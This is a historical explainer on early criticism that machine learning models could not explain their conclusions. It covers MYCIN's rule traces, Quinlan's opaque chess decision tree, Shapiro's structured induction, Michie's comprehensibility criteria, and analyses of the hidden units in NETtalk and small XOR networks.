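# The early criticism that machine learning models could not show how they reached their conclusions

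## What did critics mean when they said a learned model could not explain its conclusions?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs learn their behaviour from examples. From the 1980s on, critics complained that many of these programs gave answers without reasons. People could see a program's inputs and outputs but could not follow how it got from one to the other, and analysing the program afterwards did not reliably show them. Much of the early argument concerned medicine, where somebody has to act on the answer. The argument contributed to a research field now called explainable AI, which tries to make the conclusions of AI systems understandable to people.

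William Baxt's 1991 neural network, trained to recognise heart attacks, shows what the critics meant. Baxt tested it on 331 patients who came to a San Diego emergency room with chest pain. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022), a study of newspaper coverage of medical AI, recounts that the network caught a larger share of the heart attacks than the physicians did. But a doctor who looked inside the network to learn why it had picked out a particular patient would have found only a list of numbers. In an editorial accompanying Baxt's paper, Guerriere and Detsky expected many doctors to be reluctant to trust such a "black box". They added that doctors already rely on experts who cannot explain their own thought processes.

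Baxt's network was a learned model, which is a program that a training procedure fits to examples instead of one whose steps a programmer writes by hand. A neural network is a learned model made of simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed curve to the sum. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the weights, b is the constant, which training also sets, and f is the curve. Hidden units, whose role nobody specified, sit between the network's inputs (such as age and site of the pain) and its final output. Training typically starts from random weights. It runs patients with a known diagnosis through the network, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A small network with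 twenty inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 210 weights, and training produces only those weights and the constants.

Whether a person could read a learned model depended on the form it took, not on its having been learned from examples. A decision tree reaches its answer through a branching series of tests on the inputs, which a person can follow from the top down. Rules learned from examples can be just as readable. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a project in Illinois in which a program derived rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 confirmed cases. On 376 new cases, the learned rules got one plant wrong. Rules that the researchers had obtained by interviewing a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, were right 83 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent after he had worked to improve them. Jacobsen then adopted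 the program's rules as his own reference material.

### The standard: how MYCIN answered "why"

Critics could compare neural networks with a rival technology, the expert system, which reasons with rules its builders obtained from human specialists and can list the rules it used. Michie treated that ability as part of the definition of an expert system. He allowed that a program might be valuable software if it made good decisions but could not explain them in terms an expert could relate to, but he said it belonged in another category, such as operations research.

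The classic example of a system that could explain its reasoning was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend drugs. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and then lists the facts already established: the organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result), rod-shaped, and facultative, or able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints how the answer would be used. If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The display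 ends with the rule's label, Rule 037. The figure .8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

Typing WHY again moves up a level, and MYCIN displays the reason the category matters, which is that Rule 003 uses it to determine the organism's identity. Typing HOW moves down a level, so when the doctor asks how the program established that the organism was facultative, MYCIN gives Rule 027 and its certainty factors. For the same query about the gram stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

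MYCIN produces these explanations from a "history tree" that it builds during a consultation. Each node holds one goal and a record of how the program pursued it: what it asked the user, which rules it tried, and why any of them failed. When a rule needs a fact that MYCIN does not yet have, finding that fact becomes a new goal one level down. MYCIN answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. It can state its rules in English because its builders composed all of them from 60 basic functions and gave each function a template with blanks to fill. Because failed rules stay in the tree, MYCIN can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion, by showing what blocked the rules that would have produced it.

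This facility started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the group realised that an English version would help physicians. A 1973 essay by Gorry, at MIT, encouraged them to go further. His group had a program that gave good advice on acute kidney failure by numerical decision analysis, but he had concluded that a program should also explain its steps of deduction and the facts behind them in a physician's terms, so that an expert could correct any errors. People were therefore asking programs for reasons before the dispute over neural networks began.

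Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a MYCIN-style explanation cannot disagree with the code, because it comes directly from the code. He contrasted it with "canned text", messages that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the program. If someone changes the code but forgets to update the message, the message describes something the program no longer does.

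### What a list of rules leaves out

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) calls expert systems "inherently explainable", but some of the people who worked on them in the early 1980s were less satisfied. William Clancey found gaps in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to turn it into GUIDON, a tutor for medical students. His example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Nobody had put that chain of causes into the program, because MYCIN gave the right prescription without it.

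MYCIN's explanations also left out the reason for the order of its questions. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because someone had entered one rule before the other. A student could mistake this arbitrary order for a diagnostic strategy.

Swartout found the same limit in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. One asked why the program proposed temporarily reducing the dose. The program could print that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when blood calcium exceeded 10, but it could not print the medical reason. High calcium, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural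 pacemaker. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He reserved the word "justification" for explaining why a program's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. His remedy was to have a second program write the advisor from a store of medical facts and a store of general principles, and to keep a record of how it did so.

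A doctor who asked why a program reached a conclusion might want a trace of its steps or a justification for them. MYCIN could provide the trace but mostly could not justify the steps. A neural network was worse at both. Swartout's remedy did not carry over to it, because the training procedure changes weights to reduce the error and has no medical reasons to record.

The higher standard was not entirely clear even for people. Clancey noticed that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, and that a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon requires the chemistry of molecular bonds. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he no longer thought of a justification as an objective proof that a rule is right, but as a design rationale that people revise as they find out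 where the rule fails them. No expert system provided a complete justification either, which weakens the complaint that networks lacked one but does not affect the demand for a readable trace.

### Three claims in one complaint

*Context-sensitive autoassociative memories as expert systems in medical diagnosis*, a 2006 paper, mentions a "common fear" that neural networks are black boxes, meaning that nobody can understand well how they function and therefore nobody can trust what they recommend. This reasoning leaves out whether someone could learn how a network functions by analysing it. Critics often treated three claims as one, although each needs different evidence.

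The most modest claim was that the model is unreadable as it stands. People can see the inputs and outputs of an opaque model, or black box, but cannot follow the steps between them. This claim is hard to dispute for neural networks, although a network does have a trace. Anyone can print every multiplication and sum that led to a diagnosis, and the printout will match the program as exactly as MYCIN's rules did. But it is useless to a doctor because the intermediate quantities don't correspond to anything a doctor has a name for. Swartout had already warned that explanations taken from code work only if the names in the program stand for concepts the user understands, and a network's hidden units have no names.

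A much bolder claim is that analyzing a model after training yields no explanation of its conclusions. An explanation that a separate procedure generates after training is called a post hoc explanation. Taken literally, the bold claim was already false in the early 1990s. *Neural network having expert system functionality*, a US patent, describes the obvious method, sensitivity analysis, which changes one symptom and runs the network again to see whether the diagnosis changes. *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction* (Baxt, 1994) went further. It reported that the effects of some clinical findings on a network's heart-attack diagnosis clustered around two distinct values, depending on the context in which the finding appeared. This was a real discovery about how the network behaved, but it also meant that a short explanation such as "this symptom counts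 for so much" would have been wrong for many patients.

The version of the criticism that has lasted is that analysis yields an explanation, but one that nobody can rely on. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) describe the charge as one of approximation, meaning that the explanation imitates the model's outputs without reproducing the process behind them. They reject this as a reason to abandon post hoc explanations. They quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This argument seems weaker than it first appears, because a decision tree that matched a network on every possible input would be faithful and might be far easier to read. A hospital could replace the network with the tree and lose nothing. One has to find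 out by trying whether such a tree exists at a readable size for a given network.

### What a robust analysis would have to do

To answer the lasting version of the complaint, an explanation would have to agree with the model. Researchers call this agreement fidelity, meaning the share of cases in which the explanation's own prediction matches the model's, and they later developed formal measures of it. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, and from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems. For example, the full title of Baxt's 1994 paper says that the network based some decisions on associations that conflicted with accepted clinical teaching. An explanation that cited the accepted teaching would have satisfied most doctors but misdescribed the network. Matching predictions is still a weaker guarantee than MYCIN had, because two programs can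 reach the same answers in different ways.

An explanation would also have to be stable. Hatherley and colleagues note that training is very sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Suppose a hospital retrains its network on the same patients in a different order and the new network makes the same diagnoses. If the extracted rules now look quite different, a doctor has reason to doubt that either set describes anything about heart attacks. A small change in the input, such as a blood pressure one point higher, also should not change the stated reason for a diagnosis when the network's behaviour around that patient has hardly changed. But if the model's behaviour has changed, a faithful explanation has to change too, so stability is desirable only among explanations that already agree with the model.

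A separate demand was that explanations cover enough cases and enough kinds of question. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis (a local explanation) can be good without showing what the network will do with the next patient, while an explanation of the whole model (a global explanation) has to hold for rare cases as well as common ones. Scott and colleagues also wanted explanations to cover questions such as why the program did not use a piece of information and why it failed to reach a decision. A doctor who disagrees with the program often wants to know these things.

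Finally, people have to be able to use the explanation. A bare list of weights matches the network perfectly and covers every case, but people can't use it. Even readable code can be hard to use as an explanation. When Swartout's digitalis program described how it had handled a patient with an underactive thyroid, several of the steps it printed were internal bookkeeping, and the important fact, a lower dose, appeared only as a factor of 0.67. A programmer who knows which steps are bookkeeping can reasonably cut such an account down to what a physician needs. With a trained network, nobody knows in advance what can be cut, and any condition left out to shorten the explanation may be one that some patient's diagnosis depends on.

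## Which learned programs were first found to be unreadable?

Before anyone had built a useful learned program, people expected such programs to be hard to understand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that researchers write a program closer to a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He wrote that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though they may still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

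Turing raised the teacher's ignorance of what happens inside a learning machine as an argument, not a complaint. He was answering people who held that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He had little evidence, since he had taught one "child machine" only a few things, by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The earliest well-documented case of an expert failing to understand a learned program that worked dates from about three decades later, and involved a decision tree, the kind of model people usually cite as readable.

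### Quinlan's chess tree

In 1978 Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, taught a graduate course at Stanford. He set the class a chess problem that he thought was too complex to program by conventional means. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried the problem and then harder versions of it. Michie described this in a 1984 lecture, which was later printed as his article on expert systems.

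The problem concerns chess endgames in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. In the harder version, the program must decide whether the rook's side has a move that, whatever the reply, lets it capture the knight or give checkmate. Chess masters need up to half a minute for such a position and occasionally get one wrong. Quinlan described each position by 49 attributes, or properties that a program can check, and gave a learning program called ID3 positions labelled with the right answer.

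ID3 works in rounds. It takes a small working set of positions and builds a tree that classifies all of them correctly, choosing for each branch a test that separates the two classes well. Then it tries the tree on further positions and adds those it misclassifies to the working set. It discards the tree and builds a new one from scratch. A really hard problem can take about 20 rounds. Michie remarked that starting over shocks many people, because humans prefer to patch a theory they already have. Nothing in the procedure favours a tree that a chess player would find natural.

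ID3 built a tree with 177 nodes from 715 training positions in 34 seconds on a Cyber 172 computer, not counting the human work of choosing the attributes. The tree was as accurate as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster. But the tree was "completely opaque" to a chess master who looked at it. Michie said the master did not find even a few glimmers of sense in it.

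Michie did not say who the master was or how long he studied the tree, so this account is anecdotal. But he added that his laboratory had repeatedly seen the same thing with other chess material, and that industrial associates had seen it in circuit-board fault finding and process control.

Anyone who could answer the 49 questions about chess could follow a single position from the top of the tree to its verdict, and would then have a trace of the kind MYCIN printed. But the chess master could not read the tree, presumably because it did not show what the positions on one branch had in common, or why a test came where it did.

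A learned tree could be accurate but unreadable even when the chess problem was simple. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), Michie describes a much simpler task, deciding whether an arrangement of two kings and a white rook is illegal. It is illegal if two pieces share a square, if the kings are adjacent, or if the rook attacks the black king with nothing in between. A professional statistician worked this out from raw board coordinates in two days. Trees trained on 700 examples of the same coordinates did no better than always guessing "legal", which is right 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers added 15 new attributes, each the difference between two coordinates, the trees classified about 98 per cent of new cases correctly. Yet each tree still had some 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie could see no clear theory in it.

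### Michie's worry about control software

Michie accepted that some applications can tolerate a black box, but not the control software of a nuclear power station or NORAD, the American system that warns of nuclear attack. He did not think learning was the only source of obscurity. A two-year study by his group for the European Economic Community had found worrying opacity in hand-written control software. He feared that a cheap automatic source of unreadable code would make this worse.

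Michie and Johnston (1984) presented the argument to general readers in *The Creative Computer*. They wrote that designers had traditionally tried to use machines as efficiently as possible, but would now have to aim for processes that people could follow. They warned that systems outside the "human window" would become so complex and opaque that nobody could control them. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) explains that the window comes from limits on how much the brain can store and compute. A program inside the window is small enough to remember and quick enough to work through. A table that lists the right answer for every position in an endgame requires almost no calculation but is too large to memorise, while a program that searches all the possible continuations may be short but requires too much calculation for anyone to run it in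 their head.

There was already some evidence that opaque automation could do harm. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), a thesis from Michie's group, retells the case of a Hoogovens steel mill where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975 after a highly automated control system was introduced. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. They waited until things were clearly going wrong and then intervened too late, so the mill produced less than plants with traditional controls. Nothing suggests that the mill's programs were learned, so the case is evidence about opaque automation in general.

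### Shapiro's remedy

In his thesis, Alen Shapiro developed a way of learning trees that people could read, which he called structured induction. It splits a large task into smaller procedures, as programmers do. It also relies on an earlier observation by Michie's group that experts can usually name the properties that matter and pick instructive examples, but cannot state how they combine those properties into a judgement.

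First, an expert lists the properties of a position that bear on the decision. If a programmer can code a property directly, it becomes an attribute. Otherwise it becomes a subproblem with its own list of properties, and the splitting continues until every property at the lowest level can be coded directly.

Learning then proceeds from the bottom up. For each subproblem, the expert supplies example positions with their answers, and ID3 learns a small tree from them. The expert reads the tree and tries it on new positions. Any position it gets wrong is added to the examples, and ID3 learns again. If two positions have identical attributes but different answers, this "clash" means that the expert has made a mistake or that an attribute is missing or badly defined. Once the expert approves the tree, the subproblem gets a meaningful name and becomes a single attribute one level up.

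Shapiro's main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and rook, and White is to move. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and the program had to determine whether White wins from a given position. None of the chess books he consulted covered this ending. White wins unless something delays the pawn, so the subproblems were kinds of delay, such as White's king being in check or standing on the square the pawn needs.

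The finished solution consisted of nine small trees on four levels, each using at most seven attributes. Every attribute and subproblem had a question in English, such as whether White can safely capture the black rook. The program could print these questions and their answers as it worked through a position, which gave a trace in chess terms. Shapiro also used ID3 to learn single, unstructured trees from the same basic attributes, which allowed a fair comparison with the structured solution.

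| | Single unstructured tree | Structured solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 | 9 |
| Nodes in total | about 96 on average | 108 |
| Training examples needed | about 175 | 61 |
| Positions classified correctly | all 209,718 | all 209,718 |
| Computing cost per position (kilobyte-seconds) | 0.114 | 0.135 |

The readable solution was the larger one, but its nodes were grouped into short pieces with names that a chess player recognised. The single trees took only about 15 per cent less computing to run.

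Shapiro tried to measure how much the expert's division of the problem contributed. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 positions, a fraction p of about 0.62, so the uncertainty about a random position is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or 0.959 bits. A perfect classifier removes all of it. Shapiro took the 61 examples that had been enough for the structured solution and trained 66 single trees on them without the structure. These trees were right on about 72 per cent of positions, compared with 62 per cent for always guessing "won", and removed an average of only 0.151 bits. He credited the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84 per cent of the total, to the expert's structure, but conceded that the figure may partly reflect ID3's trouble in handling all the attributes at once.

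An easier ending, king and pawn against king, took about six person-weeks of human labour, and the harder one took ten. After four weeks, the solution to the harder ending misclassified 1,918 positions, less than one per cent. Reducing that to 15 errors took another six weeks, with the American chess master Danny Kopec supplying examples. By then Shapiro had a complete database of correct answers, and the printed traces helped him fix all 15 in under two hours. These figures exclude the time he spent writing the tools.

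It is unfair to compare Shapiro's ten weeks with Quinlan's 34 seconds, because the 34 seconds do not include the time spent inventing Quinlan's 49 attributes. Shapiro also did not know how he would have found adequate attributes for a single tree without first doing the structured work.

The thesis also shows that a structured solution can still be hard to understand. For the easier ending, Shapiro had a complete database of answers from the start, and he often adjusted the definition of an attribute to fix a single error. The trees stayed simple, but the attributes they tested became cumbersome and, in his words, "internally opaque".

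In the harder ending, the program reached some correct answers through the wrong tests. It had a test for checkmate, yet it used tests for other delays to classify two positions in which White was already checkmated. A printed trace would have described the program's steps exactly but taught a student something odd about chess. Shapiro wanted experts to be able to prevent this by imposing rules on the order of tests.

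It is harder to say how readable the trees were, because Shapiro graded them himself, on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Michie later reported that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt it exceeded their own grasp of the ending at every level. Neither Shapiro's grades nor the specialists' impressions tested whether people understood the system.

### Where the remedy was used, and where it ran out

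Structured induction worked outside chess. Michie's 1984 lecture describes WILLARD, a program of thirty modules, each holding one rule, that forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Its builders used about 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations, and the program could explain its reasoning on demand. By 1995 a Swedish company had a value-added tax advice system with more than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules.

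Academic researchers mostly ignored the method, which Michie blamed on how much of experts' time it took. A company could write a number of hours per month into a contract, but a university could not. He compared recruiting a specialist to a software project with persuading water to flow uphill.

The method also assumes that some expert has useful concepts to offer. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, looked at the endgame of two bishops against a queen, which has some hundred million positions. They asked thirteen grandmasters to divide a long winning line into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. The same project supported Stephen Muggleton's work on programs that invent the intermediate concepts themselves. Such programs would save the expert's time but would also produce concepts that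 no person had named.

### Testing whether people learn from the machine

In 1988 Michie proposed judging learning programs by what people could learn from them as well as by their accuracy. A program meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve as it sees more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the program must teach its hypothesis to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) places most modern machine learning in the weak category, including AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go.

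Whether Quinlan's tree meets the strong criterion depends on how the criterion is described. The tree is symbolic, so it passes if symbols are enough. It fails under the slightly different description in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction*, which requires a form that people can comprehend. The ultra-strong criterion avoids this problem because it makes explanation an empirical question, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Researchers can give people the explanation and see whether they do better.

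Nobody applied the ultra-strong criterion for almost thirty years. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of a measurable definition of comprehension, while the field came to judge programs by accuracy alone. They supplied a definition based on how accurately people classify new cases. Let C(S, E) be the average accuracy of people from a population S after briefly studying the examples E. Let C(S, M(E)) be their average accuracy after briefly studying the program that a learning algorithm M derived from E. The criterion requires C(S, M(E)) to be higher than C(S, E).

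Their first experiment looked at what makes a program comprehensible. The participants were 78 students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They read short programs that defined four family relations, such as "grandparent" and "ancestor", and answered seven questions about each. Some saw programs containing the words "mother" and "father", while others saw "q1" and "q2" instead. Average scores were higher with the familiar words on all four programs, though the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather".

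Students who could say what relation a program defined did much better. On "ancestor" they averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who named the relation wrongly. Scores were lowest on that program even though it was one of the shorter ones, which suggests that length doesn't predict difficulty well, but the students also did it last and may have been tired. Some versions of the programs included a helper concept equivalent to "parent" but with the meaningless name "p1". The helper made the longest program much shorter, but it helped readers only marginally there and did not generally help them elsewhere. Splitting a problem into parts may therefore not help readers much when the parts have no meaningful names.

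Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 other students at Osnabrück, disguising the "grandparent" relation as chemistry. Students saw a list of substances linked by two reactions, q1 and q2, and test results showing that some pairs were "exothermic" and others were not. The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from one substance to the other. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, had found this from the examples and expressed it as four one-line rules.

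Twenty-two students first tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an attempt, and one got it right. The researchers excluded that student from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs, and 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. A separate group of 21 saw the rules after an unrelated task, without first attempting the problem, and averaged 4.33. The difference from 5.24 was not statistically significant, so the rules seem to explain most of the gain, though practice on the first set of questions might explain some of it.

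This is good evidence that a learned program can teach people something they fail to find in the data, but the case was very favourable because the rules were four lines long and the students could already read Prolog. The scores also do not separate students who saw the idea of "two reactions in a row" from those who applied the four rules mechanically.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports that explanations can also harm performance. In its experiments, people learned simple two-person games with help from a machine-learned theory. They performed significantly better than people who learned alone when the theory stayed within a "cognitive window", a limit on complexity similar to Michie's human window, and significantly worse when it did not. Both kinds of theory were symbolic, so symbolic form alone is not enough to meet Michie's strong criterion.

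### Are trees readable and networks not?

The chess work suggests that a decision tree's form alone does not make it readable. Readability depended on whether the tests were clear and came in short runs, and whether the parts had names that meant something to the reader. The soybean rules that Barry Jacobsen adopted met these conditions well enough without special effort, because the problem was simple. Quinlan's tree and the trees for the illegal chess positions did not.

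Trees still differ from neural networks. Even the opaque tree used questions that a chess player could answer, so a reader could at least check each step of a single decision, whereas a network's hidden units don't come with such questions. Shapiro could also build his readable trees from the same attributes as the opaque ones, because the attributes were already terms that chess players used.

He got the readable trees by putting the experts' concepts in before the learning started and having experts check each piece as it grew, rather than by analysing an opaque tree after training. So even after researchers converted a neural network into a decision tree to explain it, the tree might be as opaque to a doctor as Quinlan's was to the chess master.

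## Why could a conclusion not be read off a trained neural network?

Michie's examples were decision trees and control programs because neural networks were out of favour at the time. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy over neural networks that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Much of the new interest came from backpropagation, a procedure for training networks with hidden units, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986. In the summer of 1987, DARPA, the American defence research agency, commissioned a group of advisers to plan a neural network initiative.

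The complaint about explanations soon reached the trade press, in a February 1988 *Computerworld* article called "Neural networks: Glamour and glitches". The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Feb. 15, 1988* summarises two of the glitches. Networks might "pick out bogus variables", and, unlike rule-based systems, they could not explain their decisions. The two worries are connected, because someone who doesn't know which variables a network relies on can't tell if any of them are bogus.

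Some of the difficulty comes from the training procedure. Backpropagation works backwards from the errors in the network's outputs and gives each hidden unit a share of them. In the version that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, set out, hidden unit i gets the error signal

δᵢ = f′(Eᵢ) × Σⱼ wⱼᵢδⱼ

Here δⱼ is the error signal of unit j in the next layer, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and f′(Eᵢ) is the slope of unit i's curve at its current total input. Training then changes unit i's incoming weights in proportion to δᵢ. Nothing in the formula refers to a symptom, a letter or any other concept. Training can split the task among the hidden units in any way that reduces the error.

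### Two networks that agree but work differently

Two of the obstacles appear even in a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, like a staircase light with a switch at each end. Each unit fires (outputs 1) if its sum exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs 0.

In network A, hidden unit h1 fires if x1 + x2 > 0.5, and h2 fires if x1 + x2 > 1.5. The output fires if h1 − h2 > 0.5. In network B, h1 fires if x1 − x2 > 0.5, and h2 fires if x2 − x1 > 0.5. The output fires if h1 + h2 > 0.5.

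| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output in all four cases but compute it differently. In A, h1 detects that at least one input is on, and h2 detects that both are. In B, one hidden unit detects that only x1 is on, and the other detects that only x2 is on. When both inputs are on, A's output is off because h2 cancels h1, while B's output is off because neither hidden unit fires. Someone who knew only the inputs and outputs could not tell which explanation was right.

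The weights are also misleading about whether x1 matters. A natural way to measure its influence is to multiply the weights along each path from x1 to the output and add the products. In A, the path through h1 gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the path through h2 gives 1 × (−1) = −1. In B, the paths give 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × 1 = −1. Both totals are zero, which suggests that x1 has no influence, yet switching x1 always changes the output.

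A better formula would not entirely solve this, because the inputs interact. Turning x1 on turns the output on when x2 is off, but turns the output off when x2 is on. No single score for x1 can describe both effects, and their average is zero again. Baxt's heart-attack network seems to have had the same property, since the effect of some clinical findings depended on the context.

A designer also cannot avoid the interaction by leaving out the hidden units. Without them, the output would fire whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeded a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t, and their sum must exceed 2t, which is at least t. The output would then also fire when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

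### Concepts spread over many units

A and B have hidden units that are easy to name, but this was rarely true of larger networks. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk learned to pronounce English text. It took seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Each position had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs that stood mostly for features of speech, such as whether a sound is voiced.

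NETtalk had 18,629 weights, counting the thresholds. Only one input unit in each of the seven positions is on at a time, so for any one letter, each of the 80 hidden units adds up seven weights and then passes its result through 26 more. Fully tracing how the network pronounced one letter would therefore involve 80 × 33 = 2,640 weights, not counting the thresholds.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined a version of NETtalk that got 95 per cent of the sounds right in the 1,000 most common English words. On average, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. This is a distributed representation, which spreads each concept over many units and gives each unit a part in many concepts. Anyone looking in NETtalk for a spelling rule, such as that c is usually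 soft before e, i or y, would probably have had to piece it together from many units that were also doing other things.

The spreading made the network hard to break. NETtalk's weights had an average size of about 0.8, and adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each one had little effect on its performance. No single unit or connection was essential. This made the network harder to analyze, because an analyst often wants to find out what a part does by removing it and seeing what goes wrong.

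Most single units were hard to label, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked for patterns across the whole hidden layer. They listed 79 correspondences between letters and sounds, such as the c in "cat" and the c in "cell". For each correspondence, they averaged each hidden unit's activity over every instance in the training words, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure then joined the most similar lists, and then the resulting groups, until all of them formed a single tree.

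The tree separated vowels completely from consonants. Vowels then grouped mainly by letter, while consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded. The researchers repeated this for three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units with the same function in different networks. But the three trees were the same apart from some details. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a further analysis, added factor analysis, a second statistical technique, and again found that the main division was between vowels and consonants.

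This was progress because the analysis found something stable beneath weights that looked unrelated. It also suggests that having different weights compute the same function is less of an obstacle when researchers compare whole patterns of activity instead of single units. But the trees describe how NETtalk treated letters on average and don't explain why it mispronounced a particular word.

The method also relied on the researchers already having suitable categories. They sorted the cases by letter and sound before averaging, so the averages could easily have hidden a category that cut across those groups. Linguists had long studied English pronunciation and could supply a list of letter-sound correspondences, but it is less obvious what the equivalent list would be for a network that diagnoses chest pain.

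Other researchers drew networks as diagrams of units and connections, with the weights marked on the lines. Browne and Swift (2020) say in *Semantics and explanation* that these diagrams became harder to interpret as networks grew during the 1990s, and that units with a clear meaning still seemed to be the exception in the much larger image networks of the 2010s.

### Was the problem just size?

A sonar network from the same period suggests that size was only part of the problem. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published an analysis of the hidden units in networks that distinguished sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock of roughly the same shape. They used 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, each reduced to 60 numbers representing the energy in different frequency bands. In one series of experiments, they trained networks on half of the echoes and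 tested them on the other half, choosing the halves so that both covered the full range of angles. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that accompanies the data, gives their average results over ten runs. The number of connections follows from the design, which had 60 inputs and two outputs.

| Hidden units | Connections | Test echoes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 73.1% |
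| 2 | 124 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 186 | 87.6% |
| 6 | 372 | 89.3% |
| 12 | 744 | 90.4% |
| 24 | 1,488 | 89.2% |

A network without hidden units is fairly easy to read, because each frequency band adds to or subtracts from the case for each answer. Adding two hidden units required only four more connections but raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the bands interact, but a separate score for each band is inadequate when they do. Going from three hidden units to 24 required eight times as many connections and raised accuracy by less than two points. For this task, someone who wanted to understand the network could have chosen a small one and lost little accuracy, but avoiding the interactions would have lost much more.

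### Which inputs mattered?

A doctor might be satisfied with a list of the findings that mattered most, without needing to know what the hidden units do. The size of the weights, the obvious place to look, is a poor guide to which findings those are. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization*, which compared the inside of a network to "a big pile of goo", explained why. A unit's strong connections may cancel each other out, as in networks A and B. The units it feeds may already be so close to their maximum or minimum output that more input makes no difference, or they may have only weak connections to the next layer. A unit with large weights may also have an almost constant output, so it never distinguishes one case from another.

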